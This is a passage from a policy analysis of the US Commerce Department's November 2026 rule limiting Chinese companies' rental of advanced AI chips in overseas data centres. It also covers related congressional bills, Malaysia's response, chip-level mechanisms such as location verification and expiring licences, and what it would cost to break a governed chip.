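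They worried that the scandal around Jensen Huang would help Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, pass Congress. The House had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, but it was still pending in the Senate. Reserving capacity was a sensible precaution if a new law would take months or exempt existing contracts. But BIS filed its own rule four days after the report, and the rule also covered existing services.

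The report contains no prices or signed contracts, so it doesn't show how much extra anyone was willing to pay. It does suggest that buyers saw renting and smuggling as substitutes. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said that traders inside China had started stockpiling restricted chips at the same time, because their customers expected a crackdown on smuggling too.

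## What did the US remote-access rule of November 2026 change?

Since 19 November 2026, a company that ships restricted AI chips to a foreign data centre has needed a US licence if it knows the site will give Chinese companies access to more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power. Every large rental described so far is well over that limit. Small rentals are still legal, and renting at any scale inside the United States almost certainly is too.

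### Why renting was legal until then

Export controls applied to the movement of goods, and renting out a chip does not move it. BIS stated in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary. BIS similarly held that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program or obtain its code or a licence key.

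The opinions predate BIS's October 2022 restrictions on advanced AI chips. Those restrictions gave Chinese companies a good reason to rent the chips they could no longer buy, which the opinions allowed.

The US government tried twice before 2026 to address remote access to AI chips, but neither measure took effect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but it never finalised the proposal. Even if finalised, the rule would have covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, not an independent Malaysian neocloud, and Washington would mainly have learned who the Chinese customers were.

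A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised US chip controls and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule would have limited rental indirectly, by capping how many chips most countries could import. The basic allowance was about 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could exceed it. The cluster that Aolani plans for ByteDance comes to about 1.44 billion TPP, nearly twice Malaysia's basic allowance.

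### How the rule works

BIS issued the rule a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

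The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip and does not declare remote access to be an export. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 includes China, Russia and Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

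If a Chinese tenant arrives after the chips do, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the data centre's owner or operator to get a licence. BIS can require this even though the chips haven't moved, because the export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer.

Most of the companies involved are not American, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a little controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. A supplier cannot escape the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

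The ultimate-parent test covers the usual arrangement, in which a Chinese company rents through a foreign subsidiary. Apex is a Singapore company, but its parent is Alibaba, so renting to Apex counts as renting to a Chinese company. The rule also covers "indirect" access, which should catch a middleman who leases a cluster and sublets it. Suppliers and data centres have to check their customers for Chinese ownership or control. That could be hard, since C4ADS had to trace Megaspeed's owners through a web of companies and reached only a tentative conclusion. A start-up with Chinese founders but a genuine headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent seems to fall outside the test.

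#### A licence is not a ban

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling the best chips to China. Under the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in January, sales there still face a presumption of denial unless the chip, like the H200, falls below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. On paper, a Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of getting permission to rent a Blackwell in Malaysia than to buy one for use in Shanghai, though how BIS treats the first applications will matter more than the wording.

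#### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan says these reports must be monthly.

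That exemption does not extend to the control on Chinese tenants. Oracle can import chips into Johor without a country licence, but its supplier still needs a licence if the chips are for ByteDance. The two requirements combine like this for new shipments:

| Who receives the chips | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the tenants? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian provider with no Chinese tenants | Yes | No |
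| Malaysian provider serving ByteDance above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle in Johor, serving ByteDance above the threshold | No, if reported | Yes |
| Japanese provider serving Tencent above the threshold | No | Yes |
| Data centre in Virginia serving a Chinese company | No | Almost certainly not |

The country licence may be the more useful of the two for enforcement, because it lets BIS ask an ordinary Malaysian provider about its tenants before the servers ship. BIS could already do this in most of the Gulf.

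Even before the rule, contract manufacturers had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip. The rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This makes it harder for a company that loses its rented cluster to design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

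At 15,832 TPP for an H100, the threshold works out to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

The control applies only above a combined score of 12 million, so a data centre can offer up to 757 H100s without a licence. The H200 has the same score as the H100.

Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP, so the limit is 333 chips. The Blackwell chips in an NVL72 rack are slightly faster, at about 40,000 TPP each, so the limit is about 300 chips, or four full racks.

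The newer B300 is barely faster than the B200 on 8-bit numbers, but it runs about three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. The regulations use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so the B300 scores higher, at 54,000 to 60,000, and the limit falls to between 200 and 222 chips. A tenant who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic gets much less useful computing power under the threshold from B300s than from B200s.

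The known rentals are nowhere near the limit.

| Cluster | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 92 | Nearly 8 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance with Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 Blackwells | 1,440 | 120 |
| ByteDance with Oracle, Johor (reported) | 250,000 B300-equivalents | At least 9,900 | More than 800 |

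Even INF Tech, the smallest of the four, would have to give up 28 of its 32 racks to get below the threshold.

### What can a tenant train below the threshold?

It could train DeepSeek V3, the model that drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI at the turn of 2025. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the training run. On 758 H100s that takes

2,788,000 ÷ 758 = 3,678 hours,

or 153 days. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so H100s should do at least as well. The figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. With Corvino's estimate of 4.2 million chip-hours, which allows for under-reporting, the job takes 231 days.

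Five to eight months is slow but possible. Training a current frontier model would take far longer. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or a little under 10^25 in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years.

The threshold is low enough to prevent the largest training runs at a single site, but it allows much other work. Tan reckoned that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to fine-tune a leading model. A site with 300 would take about eight times as long, assuming the work scales evenly. Memory should not be an obstacle. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, and 300 Blackwells have more than 50 terabytes of fast memory between them. A Chinese company can download a strong open model and adapt it at such a site, and no one needs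 a licence for the tenant.

The limit applies to how much capacity a tenant has at once, not its total use. A company can rent 750 H100s for a year, or 6.6 million chip-hours, and stay below the limit, but renting 1,000 for a single day exceeds it with only 24,000 chip-hours.

#### Splitting the work among sites

Renting at several data centres is the obvious way around a limit that applies to each one. The rule addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting one big cluster across ten buildings with a fast network between them.

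A tenant could still rent from several unrelated providers. This works well for separate jobs, such as small experiments or running finished models. A single large training run is harder because the sites have to exchange results. In the earlier example, one exchange for a trillion-parameter model took about 27 minutes over an ordinary connection, and a normal run needs several exchanges a minute.

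Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, cut that traffic about 500-fold in tests on small models. With that reduction, a run that normally makes four exchanges a minute would work for about two hours between exchanges, so a wait of 27 minutes would be tolerable. The sites would then arguably be "linked" in the sense of the rule, but each provider would see only its own small customer and might not know that the others existed.

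The shortage of sites is a more basic obstacle. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. If each rented Chinese companies the equivalent of 757 H100s, the total would be about 88,600, slightly less than the Aolani cluster. Replacing the million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were renting would take about 1,320 such sites.

This assumes that the threshold applies to all of a site's Chinese tenants together. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each tenant has its own allowance, ten Chinese companies could each rent 757 H100s in the same building. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that its lawyers expect BIS to count the tenants' capacity together. The firm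 also recommends that companies comment on how the threshold works before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, but BIS can revise it in response to comments.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. Alibaba and Tencent also have large recommendation businesses.

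The exemption is hard to enforce because the same cluster can train both recommenders and language models. An operator would have to rely on ByteDance's description of the work or start inspecting it. Many companies now build recommenders with the same neural-network designs as language models, so the two have also grown more alike. BIS could demand evidence as a condition of using the exemption. Without that requirement, the exemption is probably the easiest part of the rule for a large tenant to abuse.

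### Are data centres inside the United States covered?

The rule probably isn't limited to overseas data centres, though BIS's wording is confusing. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", while its explanation of the control refers to data centres "wherever located".

BIS requires a licence for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer within a foreign country. An Nvidia customer's installation of a server in Virginia is none of these, even if TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, so it probably does not need a licence. "Wherever located" most likely means that the control applies in every foreign country, including allies such as Japan.

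A Chinese company can apparently still rent 10,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia without a licence, unless other controls apply, such as those on military uses. It would have to accept a greater risk of American surveillance and find a provider willing to serve it.

Congress has considered two bills that deal with this gap. The weaker one, the Cloud Security Act, would not stop the rentals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it targets rentals from US-based providers and would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

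#### The Remote Access Security Act

The stronger bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to any item under its export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then restrict the use of a chip directly, without needing a shipment or transfer to license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that the bill is also meant to clarify that BIS's authority covers some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States.

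The bill would give BIS a power but not require the agency to use it in any particular way, so nothing would change for a Chinese customer renting chips in Virginia until BIS wrote another rule.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it is still pending in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. The bill may fail despite this bipartisan support, because it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

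The annual defence bill is probably the Remote Access Security Act's best chance of becoming law. In early December Senator Jim Banks said the bill already contained export-control legislation from himself, McCormick, Cotton and Pete Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). That legislation could include the Act, but Banks's published remarks don't name it. Cotton also introduced the Senate's Chip Security Act, so Banks may have been referring to that instead when he mentioned Cotton.

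### Does BIS have the authority?

A company that wanted to fight the rule could claim that BIS needs an act of Congress to control remote access, and it could quote the bill's supporters, who argued for months that the agency lacked the power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. That argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for otherwise ordinary goods when the exporter knows they will end up in, say, a missile programme, and a licence that depends on who will use an exported chip is reasonably similar.

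BIS's position is weaker for chips that were already serving Chinese tenants. If the chips stay in place and the tenant stays the same, there is no new export and no obvious change of use. This may explain why, if these data centres miss the February deadline, BIS threatens only restrictions on future chips, not fines for continuing to serve those tenants.

BIS may also want to reopen older deals. Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. One possible basis is BIS's statement that chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China already needed a licence. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian provider buys to serve a Chinese tenant, some of the rentals that lawyers considered legal were not. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions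 and with BIS's need for a new rule, but a provider that financed its servers with a Chinese tenant's deposit has some reason to worry.

A court may never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export-control work from the usual provisions for challenging agency decisions. A company would have to show that BIS exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a rule is unreasonable. Most of those affected also depend on BIS for future licences and may prefer not to sue it.

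### Can BIS enforce it?

The US government can enforce the rule fairly easily against Nvidia, the large server makers and American clouds, because they have assets in the United States and civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction. For hardware like Aolani's, the maximum penalty would be about $5 billion.

The rule is harder to enforce against a foreign provider, particularly once the provider has its chips. The provider can rent to a shell company and say it didn't know who was behind the company. BIS would have to find out who was using the machines, and its record of doing so is poor. Journalists, not BIS, made the details of INF Tech's racks and Alibaba's payments public.

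The threat to cut off future chips matters to a neocloud that wants to grow or replace its servers every few years, but less to a company set up to serve one large contract and then close.

BIS therefore puts pressure on governments too. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It could respond with import restrictions, add licence requirements, move the country to a less favourable US country group, or put the companies involved on the Entity List. Import restrictions would cost Singapore or Malaysia far more than losing a few data-centre tenants. But penalties that severe may be hard to impose over one hidden cluster.

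### The arguments over controlling the cloud

The main argument for the rule is consistency. Before November, a seller needed a licence to ship even one Blackwell chip to a Chinese company's own data centre in Johor, yet the same company could rent 36,000 of them nearby. The Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies barred from buying chips. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI.

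BIS gives a more specific reason, which is that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This justifies limiting total computing power better than limiting each chip, since a few hundred chips are available in many places. It justifies the rule's choice of tenants less well, because the rule covers a Chinese company that trains a customer-service chatbot but not a non-Chinese company with worse intentions.

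A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December found that 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them, IANS reports. These figures do not cover renting chips.

Critics worry about harm to American industry. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* analyzed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill. It accepted that such laws would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military technology, but argued that they would also limit innovation in the United States. Cloud providers would have to check their customers more thoroughly. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advises them to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions.

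That objection applies more to the bills than to the November rule, which does not cover data centres in the United States or rentals below the threshold. The rule's costs fall mainly on foreign neoclouds, their suppliers and their lenders. A provider like Aolani, which planned to grow 25-fold to serve one Chinese customer, may have no business left if BIS refuses the licence. Nvidia loses sales if nobody else wants the chips, which is more likely now than during the spring shortage.

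The rule will probably also speed up the move to Huawei's chips, though how much depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough of them. If they can't, companies that lose rented capacity may turn to smugglers, and the locks on smuggled chips would matter more.

### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data centres should comply. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, and said Malaysia would ask the US about licensing and about services to third parties, which include Chinese tenants.

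He was less accommodating about smuggling, saying that Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and would need names and shipping documents before it could act. The next day Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported, in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, that the government would review shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies.

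Malaysia's own controls are of limited help. Its July 2025 permit rule, which requires 30 days' notice, applies to American AI chips leaving the country or passing through it. The rule doesn't give the government a register of chips coming in, and smugglers won't apply for permits.

By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that the US should give Malaysia a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. He argued that Malaysia could not enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His complaint is partly fair, since customs records may describe a shipment only as servers. But the published count of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips reportedly came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, so Malaysia could presumably learn quite a lot from its own records.

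According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by US companies go only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not agree to keep out companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest and make chips for their own markets. Neither point has much to do with renting chips. The rule deals mainly with chips entering Malaysian data centres, not finished chips leaving Malaysian factories, so Anwar may have been describing wider trade talks. His refusal leaves Malaysia free to enforce the remote-access limits while still welcoming Chinese investors.

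A list of importers, if Washington provides one, would help Malaysia look for missing chips but would do little to identify Chinese tenants, because Malaysia still does not require data centres to disclose their users.

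## Which chip mechanisms would stop a remote tenant?

Limits on cluster size or workload would constrain a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because they apply to whoever uses the chip. Location verification would not, because the chip is where its owner says it is. An expiring licence would stop the tenant only if the body that renews it asks who the customers are before doing so. Of these mechanisms, only location verification has reached the market.

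### One tenant in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian provider lawfully buys governed Blackwell chips, installs them in Johor and rents them to a company in Hangzhou. Nobody opens a server or alters the firmware.

Location verification would work correctly here but wouldn't stop a remote tenant. A chip in Johor signs its reply to the challenge, the delay is consistent with that location, and the check passes. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CSET estimate that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. Johor Bahru is closer than that to central Singapore, so a check might not show which of the two countries the chip is in, but it would easily rule out Shenzhen. Better accuracy wouldn't expose the tenant, because the check measures only the chip's location.

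An expiring licence would stop a remote tenant's work only if the issuer refused to renew it. When a chip has used up its allowance, the provider asks for another key and gets one, because it bought the chip lawfully and still has it. The tenant may not notice. The issuer needs a reason to refuse, and a basic renewal request doesn't identify who has been logging in.

Metering has a similar gap. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers the H100's existing counters the weakest basis for a meter when the owner is hostile, because Nvidia built them for debugging. A more secure meter would give an auditor a reliable figure for the work a chip had done, but it would not identify the customer.

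It would also measure the wrong quantity for the November rule, which limits capacity rather than use. A tenant with 400 idle Blackwells is over the threshold even though the meters would record almost no use.

The provider's billing records are more useful because they name the customer, and Ansari rates them as usable today. But an auditor has to trust the provider to hand over complete records. Signed meter readings could help, because the provider would have to explain any chips that had been busy for weeks without a paying customer.

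Software can also estimate what kind of work a cluster is doing. In tests Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested them on disguised workloads. A classifier might distinguish AI training from a weather simulation, but it couldn't identify whether the tenant was ByteDance or a Malaysian university.

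Limits on cluster size restrict what the chips can do together, whoever is using them. Suppose each sealed pod holds 256 chips. A tenant with 15,000 chips, the number in Tencent's Japanese deal, would get 59 pods with very slow links between them. The tenant could run finished models or many small experiments, but not one large conventional training run. Renting more pods would not help. Somebody would have to break the limit, which is harder for a tenant to arrange than for an owner because the hardware sits in another company's building.

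A workload limit that depends only on the work itself, such as a cap on the size of training runs, would apply to a remote tenant as well as an owner. A ban on Chinese customers is harder to build in, because a customer's nationality can't be determined from the calculations. The chip would have to rely on a credential from someone who had checked the customer's nationality.

### When does renting replace tampering?

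| Mechanism | What it can establish | Does renting replace breaking it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where the chip is | Yes, fully |
| Expiring licence | That the issuer still approves of the owner | Yes, unless renewal depends on the customers |
| Metering | How much work the chip has done | Partly, since the meter still counts the work but doesn't identify the tenant |
| Cluster limit | How many chips can work closely together | No, if every owner has the same limit |
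| Workload limit | That the work meets a set rule | No, if the rule concerns the work itself |

Renting a chip gives the tenant the same computation as defeating its location lock would. But the tenant still lacks physical control of the chip, and needs a provider with spare capacity and, above the November threshold, a licence.

The two "no" answers in the table depend on how regulators set the limits. A regulator that can raise a cluster cap will probably raise it for a trusted provider with large customers in Malaysia or Japan. A Chinese tenant of that provider could then use a bigger cluster than it could run on smuggled chips with the ordinary cap, so renting would partly replace breaking the limit.

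Older chips are a bigger gap, because every H100 and Blackwell now in use lacks these limits. A company that finds the new chips too restrictive can rent the old ones for as long as they remain competitive.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was voluntary until recently. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia now says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, so its description again includes the location feature that was missing in May. The feature relies on communication delays, as expected, and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

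Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025.

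Wider coverage would make diversion harder to hide, but it wouldn't affect the tenant in Johor. As Nvidia describes it, the software lets a neocloud account for its chips but not for its customers. The requirement also doesn't apply to Oracle's cluster for ByteDance, because Oracle is an American company. Nvidia handles remote access through a separate programme, under which it is applying the November rule worldwide. It also supports legislation that would give the rule explicit statutory authority.

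### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act has become less demanding since U.S. senators introduced it in May 2025. Their version gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. A House committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, allows a year. It accepts on-site audits, location checks by a trusted server, and an American operator's statement that it can account for all its chips.

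The mechanism has to show whether someone has "illegally diverted" a chip to a country such as China, and the tenant in Johor has not diverted anything. Oracle could truthfully state that it controls every chip in its Malaysian data halls even while ByteDance uses them. An on-site auditor, who can ask to see the customer records, has the best chance of noticing a tenant, but the text doesn't tell auditors to ask.

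Two other passages in Huizenga's text come closer to addressing remote access. Before it sets any requirement, the Commerce Department must study mechanisms that could show whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. Large-scale rental without a licence might now count as illegal access. The department may also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, though in export rules "end user" would usually mean the Malaysian provider. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

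The bill requires an estimate, within two years, of what it would cost to tamper with chips at scale. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. The department could order tougher mechanisms after the estimate is complete, but if the bill became law this month, the deadline for doing so could be as late as December 2030.

Congress is dealing with remote access mainly through a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator David McCormick backs that language, so it is probably part of the legislation that Banks said was already in the defence bill.

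On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach both bills to the defence bill, along with a third on chipmaking equipment. Faisal says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), more cautiously called it a "significant endorsement". Negotiators could still change the wording before releasing the final text.

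### How far off are flexible guarantees?

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would let a chip enforce rules its designers had not thought of when they made it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor that runs general-purpose checks and accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve them. Such a processor could enforce both cluster and workload limits, the ones a tenant cannot avoid by renting the same chip.

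They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. As a rough guide, they consider a cost increase significant if it adds 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a system in ordinary circumstances, or 5 per cent if regulation requires it. Five per cent of the $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani plans for ByteDance would be $125 million.

The 2027 date now looks unrealistic for hardware built into the chip. Ansari says on-chip metering, including this design, still needs research and development, and cites an earlier finding that no functional prototypes exist. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, if manufacturers began work this month, chips with built-in guarantees would replace the others at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034.

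Retrofitting could be faster. One option is to replace the network controller, which handles much of a chip's communication with other servers and is therefore a natural place to monitor a large training run. Other companies might be able to build the replacement without Nvidia's help. But an added part may be easier to separate from the chip than one inside it.

### Asking about tenants before renewing a licence

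An expiring licence does not itself reveal how a chip is used or who is renting it, but a regulator could check before renewing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only if there is evidence that the owner has used the chip within agreed limits. The same arrangement would work with evidence about the owner's customers.

The provider would first check its tenants and their ultimate parents, which the November rule already gives it reason to do. It would then send the issuer a signed list of which chips serve which companies. The issuer would add up the capacity serving Chinese companies and, if the total exceeded 12 million TPP, check for a BIS licence. It would renew the chips whose use it could approve and let the others run out.

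This would give BIS some power over chips that a provider already has, which the current rule mostly doesn't do. Even a neocloud with no plans to buy more chips would care if its existing ones stopped working.

The cut-off could be slow, because a licence of this kind limits computation rather than time. A licence that covers 30 days at peak speed would last 75 days on a chip running at 40 per cent of peak. The issuer would have to base the allowance on expected use, or add a clock that nobody can turn back.

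Nvidia already ties the supply of chips to customer checks, though not through a mechanism inside the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. A check before delivery can miss a tenant who arrives a year later, whereas a renewable licence would repeat the check at each renewal. Nvidia's ability to demand these lists also depends on neoclouds competing for scarce chips, and by late November some servers were going unsold.

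Another proposal relies on the provider rather than changing the chip. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari describes, would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For the November rule, providers would instead have to count chips in use at one time. Ansari considers customer checks feasible in the near term because a single provider can easily do them. Getting providers in different countries to share the results is much harder.

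All these schemes depend on how well the provider checks its customers. If a provider doesn't discover that a tenant has a Chinese parent company, the issuer will still renew the licence on time.

### Privacy, reliability and sovereignty

A renewal system would give its operator a running list of who rents how much computing power and where. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms for surveillance and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. Supporters can reply that the operator needs only names and chip counts. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the hardware itself would check the workload, so no auditor would see the model.

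That reply works well for code and data but less well for identity, because whoever checks a customer learns who the customer is. A local auditor could check the names and send the issuer only a yes or no. This would hide tenants' names from the US government, which would have to trust the auditor.

A mistaken refusal would be expensive. If 15,000 chips rented at $3.04 an hour stopped working, the tenant would lose almost $1.1 million a day in rent alone. Operators can replace a few chips that fail to renew, much as they replace broken ones, but a lost message or a dispute over paperwork could stop the whole cluster at once. Nvidia's objection that kill switches create a single point of failure applies to this system too.

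A grace period would prevent many of these failures. Huizenga's text similarly allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a location-check mechanism before anyone has to report a problem. The issuer could also slow the chips down before stopping them. Both remedies would also give an unauthorised tenant more time, and a few weeks could be enough to finish a large training run.

The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with engineering. Malaysia would have to accept that an American agency could switch off a Malaysian company's machines, perhaps during an unrelated trade dispute. Even the current measures cause resentment. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who worries about "vilifying an entire region" and says that honest customers who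 have already passed background checks face another layer of compliance. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had attacked the bills now in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains.

One reply is to share control of the switch with Malaysia. Petrie and Aarne's requirement that several parties approve new rules could give Malaysia a veto over changes, and an open design would let Malaysian engineers look for back doors. But the United States might not agree to a veto, because Malaysia could use it to protect a tenant the United States wanted to remove.

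The other reply is to offer looser export rules in return. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable mechanisms could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries, though they think governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would consider more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Since November, Malaysian providers have needed a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, so some might accept regular customer checks in exchange for easier imports. Rudometkin's company is willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helps its customers get approved.

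## What would it cost to break a governed chip?

There is no public estimate of what it would cost to break a fully governed AI chip, and nobody could test an estimate because no such chip has been built yet. The parts of that cost are easier to estimate, and rough numbers for each give an added cost of between a few hundred and several hundred thousand dollars per chip. Where the cost falls in that range depends mostly on whether one attack works on every chip of the same design.

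Petrie and Aarne come about as close as anyone to answering this question. They think a nation-state could probably breach today's best secure enclosures, but they say the cost of breaching each additional device is difficult to estimate.

### The parts of the cost

An attacker pays once to develop an attack, then pays again for each chip. Some chips die in the process, and the survivors lose the maker's support. Leaving support aside for a moment, one working, unlocked chip costs

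F ÷ N + (P + c) ÷ s,

where F is the development cost, N the number of chips unlocked, P the price of obtaining each chip, c the cost of attacking it, and s the share of chips that survive. If only half survive, the attacker has to buy and attack two chips to get one, which is why s divides the second term.

Developing an attack requires a laboratory, people and chips to practise on. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips with an AI model built into their circuits, puts the cost of equipment for physically reverse-engineering a chip at $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day in a rented facility. Those estimates are for a different kind of chip from a governed one, and for an attacker who only wants to copy what is on it.

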